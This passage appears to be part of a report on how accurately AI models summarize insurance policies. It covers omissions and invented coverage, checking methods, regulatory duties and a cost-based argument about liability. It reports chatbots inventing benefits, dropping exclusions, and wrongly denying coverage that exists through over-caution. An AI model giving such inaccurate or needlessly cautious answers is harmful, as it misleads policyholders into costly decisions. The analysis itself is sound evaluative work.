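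These figures are averages over very different kinds of text, of which only the EU laws resemble a contract, and the raters were not lawyers. They still point to a practical problem, because the models did best at writing summaries that read well, which readers can easily judge, but readers can't tell whether a summary is complete without reading the document.

### Privacy policies and benefit documents

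Models do well at extracting facts from privacy policies. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) compares GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with older software built for the purpose. On a task it calls policy summarization, the reported precision scores range from 90.7% to 98.2%. On a harder comparison with another tool, using a sample of ten policies, they range from 55.4% to 88.1%. Precision scores don't measure how many of a company's practices the models missed.

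Privacy policies are also easier to summarize accurately, because they mostly describe what a company does with data and rarely contain a limit that depends on an endorsement and a rider.

There is less evidence for benefit documents. The *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025) collects US laws, contracts and medical guidance on health insurance, and tests whether a model can predict the outcome of an appeal against a denial of coverage. It warns that a model could wrongly convince a patient that an appeal is hopeless. No known experiment measures how accurately a model summarizes a summary plan description (SPD), although a large share of the US case law on faulty summaries concerns SPDs.

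### Evidence borrowed from medicine and finance

Studies of medical and financial summaries can fill some of these gaps, though their source documents are very different from policies. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that flags important sentences missing from AI-generated summaries of hospital stays. Two clinicians reviewed the flagged sentences for 25 patients and confirmed an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary, counting any that at least one of them accepted. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI-written medical notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors.

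Williams, by contrast, found that unsupported claims were the most serious problem, with an average score of 1.55 out of 3. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 1,800 summaries of 200 clinical trials, but the finding rests on one person's grading of 51 outputs. The difference may also come from the sources. Williams gave the models seven short fields about each trial and asked for 150 to 200 words, so they had less to leave out and more space to fill. Insurance policies, like hospital records, are much longer than their summaries, so omissions are probably the greater danger for policies.

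Errors in financial summaries tend to repeat. Pawar and colleagues asked models for ten answers to each question about synthetic financial texts. In 99% of the cases where the model had made something up, all ten answers meant the same thing. If a policyholder asks a chatbot the same question twice and gets the same reply, that is very little evidence that the reply is correct.

### Older results, and what has changed

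Several studies that people still cite tested models that companies have since replaced. Beauchemin and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4 Turbo. *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning* (2025) tested several models ten times each on nine questions about a Chubb insurance policy. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 81%, and two questions accounted for nearly all its errors. It got a question about a police officer injured off duty wrong all ten times, and one about a self-inflicted injury wrong seven times.

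Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reports on a 2025 study in which ten models wrote almost 5,000 summaries of scientific papers. In the worst case, 73% of summaries had inaccurate conclusions. Such exaggeration often comes from dropping a qualifier, but the study did not test summaries of contracts or policies.

Newer models are clearly better at applying one rule to one set of facts. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 95.5% on single rules and the perfect scores on the original construction questions would have been surprising in early 2025. It is less clear whether models have improved as much at combining many rules or at deciding what a particular reader needs to know, because the tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

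### Errors that would change a coverage decision

Each existing study covers only part of the question. *InsClaimBench* measures decisions rather than summaries, Dou and colleagues measured summaries of documents other than policies, and Beauchemin and colleagues used insurance clauses without the rest of the form. None of these studies graded a summary's errors by their consequences for the reader.

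It is unclear whether AI models more often deny coverage that exists or promise coverage that doesn't. The law firm McGuireWoods warns that the models are too cautious, and that policyholders who get a "no coverage" answer are abandoning valid claims. The firm gives no measurements, and it recommends hiring a coverage lawyer, a service it sells. Simpson and colleagues found both kinds of error. In their first round of tests, in March 2026, every mistake was a wrongful refusal. On harder questions a month later, three models made the same mistake of promising coverage that did not exist.

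A better experiment would use real policies, including their endorsements, and specific readers, such as an owner about to cancel a leak policy. Coverage lawyers would list the terms that matter to each reader before seeing any summary. Several strong models would then write the summaries, and the lawyers would record what each error would lead the reader to do and how much that would cost. This scoring would put the error in Summary B at $20,000 and the error in Summary C at the price of a hotel room.

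## Checking a generated summary, and who should do it

Checking a generated summary can catch many errors before a reader acts on it. Different checks find different faults, so an issuer that uses only one will miss some conflicts. For example, a summary of the water-damage policy might read, "The policy covers sudden and accidental water damage, such as a burst pipe. It also pays for a hotel during repairs." The first sentence is true, but the hotel benefit is invented, and the summary doesn't mention slow leaks.

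### Linking each claim to a passage

A chatbot can link each claim in a summary to the passage that supports it, so that a reader can compare the two. The sentence about burst pipes would link to the main form. The hotel sentence would have no passage to link to, which should show the reader that it is unsupported. The links would not reveal the missing exclusion, because the summary doesn't mention it.

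Links can also be wrong. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced errors in AI-Q, a system of AI agents that writes research reports. The coordinating agent caused 84.7% of the errors, and about 70% of its errors involved citations. Better instructions on citing reduced those figures to 77% and 60%.

A claim in a summary can be misleading even when its link leads to the right passage. *SemanticCite* (2025), a paper on checking academic citations, lists among common errors citing a real source but omitting one of the source's critical qualifications. For example, a summary might say "The policy pays up to $10,000 for slow leaks" and link to an endorsement that pays only for leaks the owner could not have noticed. A reader who opens the link will see the condition.

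The design of a summary tool affects whether readers check the source. In a lab study, *Attribution Gradients* (2025) let people expand the evidence behind an AI answer about research papers without leaving the page. They corrected the AI's claims substantially better than people using a chat tool, with similar effort. But links also make people more confident. An earlier study of legal summaries found that highlighting the source text increased experts' trust and shortened their editing time, which has drawbacks as well as benefits if the summary is incomplete.

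### Having a second model test each claim

Before a reader sees the summary, an issuer can run the claim-by-claim test that researchers use for scoring. In *RH-RAG* (2026), a system for writing long documents, a model compares each claim with the five most similar source passages and labels it supported, unsupported or contradicted. If fewer than 80% of a section's claims are supported, the system revises the section, up to three times.

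This should catch the hotel benefit, but the 80% threshold could let it through if the summary also contained four true claims. An insurer should require support for every claim. The search could also leave the endorsement out of the five passages, and the model may then accept "the policy excludes all gradual leaks" based on the main form. *PrefixNLI* (2025) avoids this by testing each sentence against the entire source.

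*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) uses the separate label "ambiguous" for sentences like "water damage is covered", which are true on one reading but false on another. An insurer should treat that label as a failure, because it can't control which reading the owner adopts. The instructions in *Averaging Bias* (2026) are similarly cautious and tell the model to mark a sentence unfaithful when in doubt.

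Like linking, this check misses omissions. It also won't reveal that a policy is out of date if the second model has the same old copy as the first.

Checking improves a summary's faithfulness even when every claim in it is already linked to a source passage. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) summarized news articles using only such claims. Its method scored 0.91 for faithfulness, against 0.85 for a rival method. Without a final verification step it scored 0.86, so that step accounted for most of its lead.

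### Asking the summary and the policy the same questions

To find omissions, someone has to start from the policy. A model can answer a list of coverage questions twice, once from the policy and once from the summary alone:

| Question | Answer from the policy | Answer from the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Does it pay for a burst pipe? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it pay for a hidden slow leak? | Up to $10,000 | Not stated |
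| Does it pay for a slow leak the owner could have noticed? | No | Not stated |
| Does it pay for a hotel during repairs? | No | Yes |

The two "not stated" answers show the material omission. The hotel comes up in the comparison only because someone thought to ask about it, so some questions should also be written from the summary.

The result depends on who writes the questions. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) used a related method, in which a model lists the claims in an article and looks for each one in the summary. GPT-4o listed an average of 22 claims per article and Gemma-27b listed 14, so a summary could look more complete under one model's list than the other's. For a policy, a coverage lawyer should approve the questions and the answers. Otherwise, a model that misreads the endorsement may give the same wrong answer twice, and the comparison will show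 no conflict.

### Human review

A person who knows why the reader is asking can catch any of these faults, but people also miss obvious errors. In a dataset used by *Real-World Summarization* (2025), 30 evaluators judged each of 120 short summaries, and each evaluator also saw a test item with a very prominent made-up detail. Removing those who missed it left 19 to 22 evaluators per summary, so roughly a third had failed the test.

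Reviewers also mark correct claims as wrong. Experts rechecked a sample of passages that annotators had marked as wrong and found no error in slightly over half. The researchers suspect that annotators marked a claim as wrong when they couldn't quickly find it in a long source. Insurance policies are long too, so a reviewer would do better with the relevant clauses beside each claim.

### The deposition tool

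*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* combines several of these checks. A deposition is sworn testimony taken before a trial. The project used nine public transcripts, which average about 3,760 lines each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the summaries. A model also extracted a list of facts from each transcript, with page and line numbers, and Claude 3 Haiku marked each fact as fully present, partly present or missing in the summary.

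When a lawyer is choosing between two summaries, the tool shows which facts they share, which appear in only one and which both omit. It shows omissions and doubtful citations to a lawyer correcting a single summary. In one example, a summary mentions a $10 million "life insurance policy", but the cited testimony gives the amount without mentioning life insurance, so the tool marks the citation as insufficient.

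The project was a demonstration with no participants or measured results, so it does not show that lawyers catch more errors or work faster with the tool. Nextpoint, which employs one of the three researchers, funded it. The tool also can't report a fact as missing if the model never put it on the list. The researchers want to let users add facts and mark the vital ones, which would help a coverage lawyer make sure the list includes the endorsement.

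### Who already has a duty to check

Courts judge whether an ERISA fiduciary was prudent mainly by the process it followed rather than the outcome. An administrator that sent employees an AI-drafted SPD without reading it would have difficulty defending that process. No known decision settles how much testing of a chatbot is enough. In the Ninth Circuit, the fiduciary duty may not cover answers that only apply a formula.

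US insurers have more specific guidance. In December 2023, the NAIC adopted a model bulletin reminding insurers that AI-supported decisions and actions affecting consumers must comply with insurance law (NAIC, 2023). According to the law firm Day Pitney, those decisions must not be inaccurate or arbitrary, and under the bulletin insurers should maintain a written program for governing AI. The bulletin only encourages them to test for errors, and it puts no direct duties on vendors, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out. *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers* (Hilton, 2025) reported that 24 states had adopted the bulletin but that regulators disagreed about going further with a model law.

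The main follow-up in 2026 is a set of questions that examiners can ask insurers, which 12 states tested. The August draft in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) covers how an insurer tests its high-risk models, when it last tested them, how it oversees vendors, and how it tracks complaints. The draft does not replace the bulletin, and its questions about an insurer's AI program create no new requirements. The regulators planned to adopt a final version in the fall, but the outcome is not known as of early December.

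A chatbot that explains policies might not receive the closest scrutiny. The draft lists chatbots under customer service, but its definition of "direct consumer impact" centers on systems that make or recommend decisions about matters such as eligibility, premiums and claims. Systems that provide information without suggesting a decision belong to a separate category, "support". A chatbot's answer that "water damage is covered" looks like mere information to the insurer, but it may lead the owner to cancel another policy.

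At the group's August meeting, Gennady Stolyarov, a Nevada regulator, said a chatbot's invented answer was fundamentally correctable because someone at the insurer could step in with the right information. He was comparing it with an AI agent that irreversibly deletes an insurer's claims data. The comparison is fair from the insurer's side, but a correction helps the homeowner only if it arrives before the leak. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, told the same meeting that insurers should retest a system when a vendor updates it, and that a human reviewer needs enough time and authority to reject its output.

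States are still working on their own rules. Connecticut has proposed ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims (Rodriguez, 2026). The regulators' association is also considering a register of outside vendors whose data or models directly affect consumers (Mondaq).

Lawyers have to check AI output as part of their duty of competence. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, a lawyer who uses AI to summarize many long contracts may not need to review every one by hand if the lawyer first tests the tool on a smaller set and finds the summaries accurate. National Law Review's *The American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI* (2026) objects that the sample may not resemble the other contracts and that the tool may change between the test and the real work. The article accepts such a test as support for a first pass, but argues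 that any further reliance should reflect the risk of a missed provision.

A small test is also weaker evidence of a tool's accuracy than it seems. If 2% of the tool's summaries contain a serious error, a lawyer who checks 50 has a 36% chance of finding no serious errors. Checking 150 reduces that chance to about 5%.

These duties protect clients, so they don't help a homeowner misled by an insurer's chatbot. *AI in Insurance Claims and Legal Practice* (2026), from the law firm Wilson Elser, recommends that insurance claims staff also check every AI output against the policy's wording.

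### The cheapest way to avoid a loss

Existing duties leave many losses unassigned. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing a loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. That party will then take a precaution if it costs less than the losses it prevents. If someone else bears the loss, the party who could cheaply prevent it may not do so.

Suppose an insurer gives one fixed summary to 10,000 policyholders, under these assumptions:

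- **Error rate:** there is a 2% chance that the summary contains a serious error.
- **Loss per error:** if it does, 100 readers who are about to cancel other cover lose $20,000 each, and the rest lose nothing. That averages $200 per reader.
- **Issuer's check:** a lawyer spends ten hours on it at $500 an hour, or $5,000, and catches 90% of errors.
- **Reader's check:** a reader spends an hour on it, worth $30, and catches half of them.

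If nobody checks, the expected loss is 2% × 10,000 × $200, or $40,000. The lawyer's check reduces that to $4,000, or $9,000 including the cost of the check. If every reader checks instead, they spend time worth $300,000 and the expected loss is still $20,000.

It would be cheaper if only the 100 readers about to cancel checked the summary. They would spend $3,000 and lose $20,000, a total of $23,000. Without the lawyer's check, an hour's reading would gain each of them $200 on average, so reading would be sensible. Once the lawyer has checked the summary, the gain falls to $20, less than the hour is worth. This is a good reason not to blame readers for trusting a printed summary that the issuer should have checked.

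### When every reader gets a different summary

Now the insurer replaces the booklet with a chatbot that writes a new summary for each reader, and everything else stays the same. The expected loss is still $40,000, but about 200 readers now get a wrong summary, whereas with the booklet there was a 2% chance that all 10,000 would.

A single check by the lawyer no longer covers every reader. The lawyer spends $5,000 worth of time learning the policy, then perhaps six minutes, or $50, checking each summary. Checking them all costs $505,000, including the time to learn the policy, which is far more than the losses it would prevent.

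An automatic check is cheaper. The lawyer charges the same $5,000 to list the terms that matter, and a model compares each summary with the list for ten cents. If this check worked as well as Fox and colleagues' more sensitive method did on medical notes, it would flag 37% of the 200 wrong summaries, or 74, along with 6% of the correct ones, or 588. Paying the lawyer to review all 662 flagged summaries would cost $33,100 and prevent at most $14,800 in losses. It makes more sense for the chatbot to show the reader the full clause when a summary is flagged. The calculations below assume that this prevents the loss.

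The insurer can also go back to fixed text where possible. Suppose 100 standard answers, each checked by the lawyer, would serve 80% of readers. The chatbot would then write new text only for the other 20%, and that text would be checked automatically.

| Who or what does the checking | Total cost with one fixed summary | Total cost with fresh summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $40,000 | $40,000 |
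| All 10,000 readers | $320,000 | $320,000 |
| Only the 100 readers about to cancel other cover | $23,000 | $23,000 |
| The lawyer, for every text | $9,000 | $509,000 |
| An automatic check | $30,200 | $31,200 |
| The lawyer for standard answers, an automatic check for the rest | Not needed | $18,440 |

The issuer can still prevent most of the loss at the lowest cost, but its advantage is much smaller. The reader's check also becomes more valuable. Even with the arrangement in the last row, a reader about to cancel gains about $41 on average from a $30 check. An insurer could reduce that $30 by having the chatbot ask whether the reader plans to cancel anything and, if so, open the right page.

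These calculations depend on the invented figures, and one assumption favors the standard answers. Readers with unusual endorsements are more likely to need fresh text and may also have the most to lose, so the insurer should spend more on checking the remaining 20% than their number alone would justify.

If the lawyer reads a sample of 150 conversations for $7,500, the insurer learns roughly how often the chatbot is wrong, but the other 9,850 readers get no direct protection. Sampling is more useful when the same mistake recurs, as it often did in Pawar and colleagues' tests. If one misreading of the endorsement causes most of the 200 wrong summaries, the insurer can fix those after finding it once. The sample should include plenty of risky conversations, such as those containing the word "cancel", and the insurer should repeat the sampling whenever the model or the policy changes.

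### Keeping a record

A generated answer may be lost once the reader closes the window, unlike a printed booklet, which anyone can get a copy of later. The insurer should therefore store the question and answer, the date, the version of the model and its instructions, the policy and endorsements it used, and any clause or warning it displayed. The answer alone would not show whether the chatbot misread the endorsement or never received it.

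Storing answers can also prevent losses. An insurer that finds a false sentence about slow leaks can search for everyone who received it and write to them before their pipes leak. This requires a record of which customer received each answer, so the insurer also has to protect those records.

An insurer may have a reason to keep fewer records. Wilson Elser warns that a policyholder who sues may obtain the prompts claims staff typed into an AI tool, and a chatbot's transcripts could be just as damaging. The questions about high-risk models in the regulators' August draft don't cover whether an insurer keeps its conversations with customers. Courts could give issuers a reason to keep records by accepting a reader's credible account when the issuer chose not to keep one. In *Moffatt*, the tribunal drew a similar inference against Air Canada when the airline gave no evidence of the real fare.

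The issuer is better placed to keep records of conversations with its own chatbot. Someone who pastes a lease into a general-purpose model should save the conversation and a copy of the pasted text, because the landlord has neither.

### Would issuers stop offering summaries?

Under strict liability, an issuer would pay for the losses its summaries cause even if it had checked them carefully. The usual objection is that issuers would stop offering summaries. Readers would have only the full policy, which most of them won't read, and might make worse decisions than with a summary that is right 98% of the time.

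In the example, the insurer's best arrangement costs $10,200 in checking and leaves $8,240 in expected losses. Strict liability would make the insurer pay for those losses too, at about 82 cents per reader. An insurer whose chatbot saves even one phone call per customer would probably keep the chatbot. Without strict liability, the losses fall on the occasional homeowner who loses $20,000 and is much less able to absorb it than the insurer.

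The objection is stronger for small issuers. An insurer with 200 customers would pay almost the same $10,000 to prepare its standard answers, or $50 per customer, and might well switch the chatbot off. It could instead buy a tested chatbot from a vendor that spreads the cost over many insurers, though someone would still have to check the answers against the insurer's own policies. Insurers would also have more reason to withdraw their chatbots if they had to honor every promise a chatbot invented than if they owed a reader only the losses caused by relying on the promise.

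Issuers can't withdraw a summary that the law requires, such as an SPD or an EU key information document, but they can make it longer and more defensive, as many employers did when courts enforced SPDs. A chatbot could likewise add so many exceptions to every answer that the answer is hard to find. That would be a reason to judge an answer by whether it makes the relevant exception clear, so that adding irrelevant ones wouldn't protect the issuer.

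Under a negligence rule, which is milder, the issuer would pay only if it had skipped a check that cost less than the losses it would have prevented. This gives a careful issuer less reason to withdraw, but the homeowner would have to prove what testing the insurer had done, using records that only the insurer holds. A court could ease this burden by requiring the issuer to show its tests once the reader has proved that the answer was wrong.
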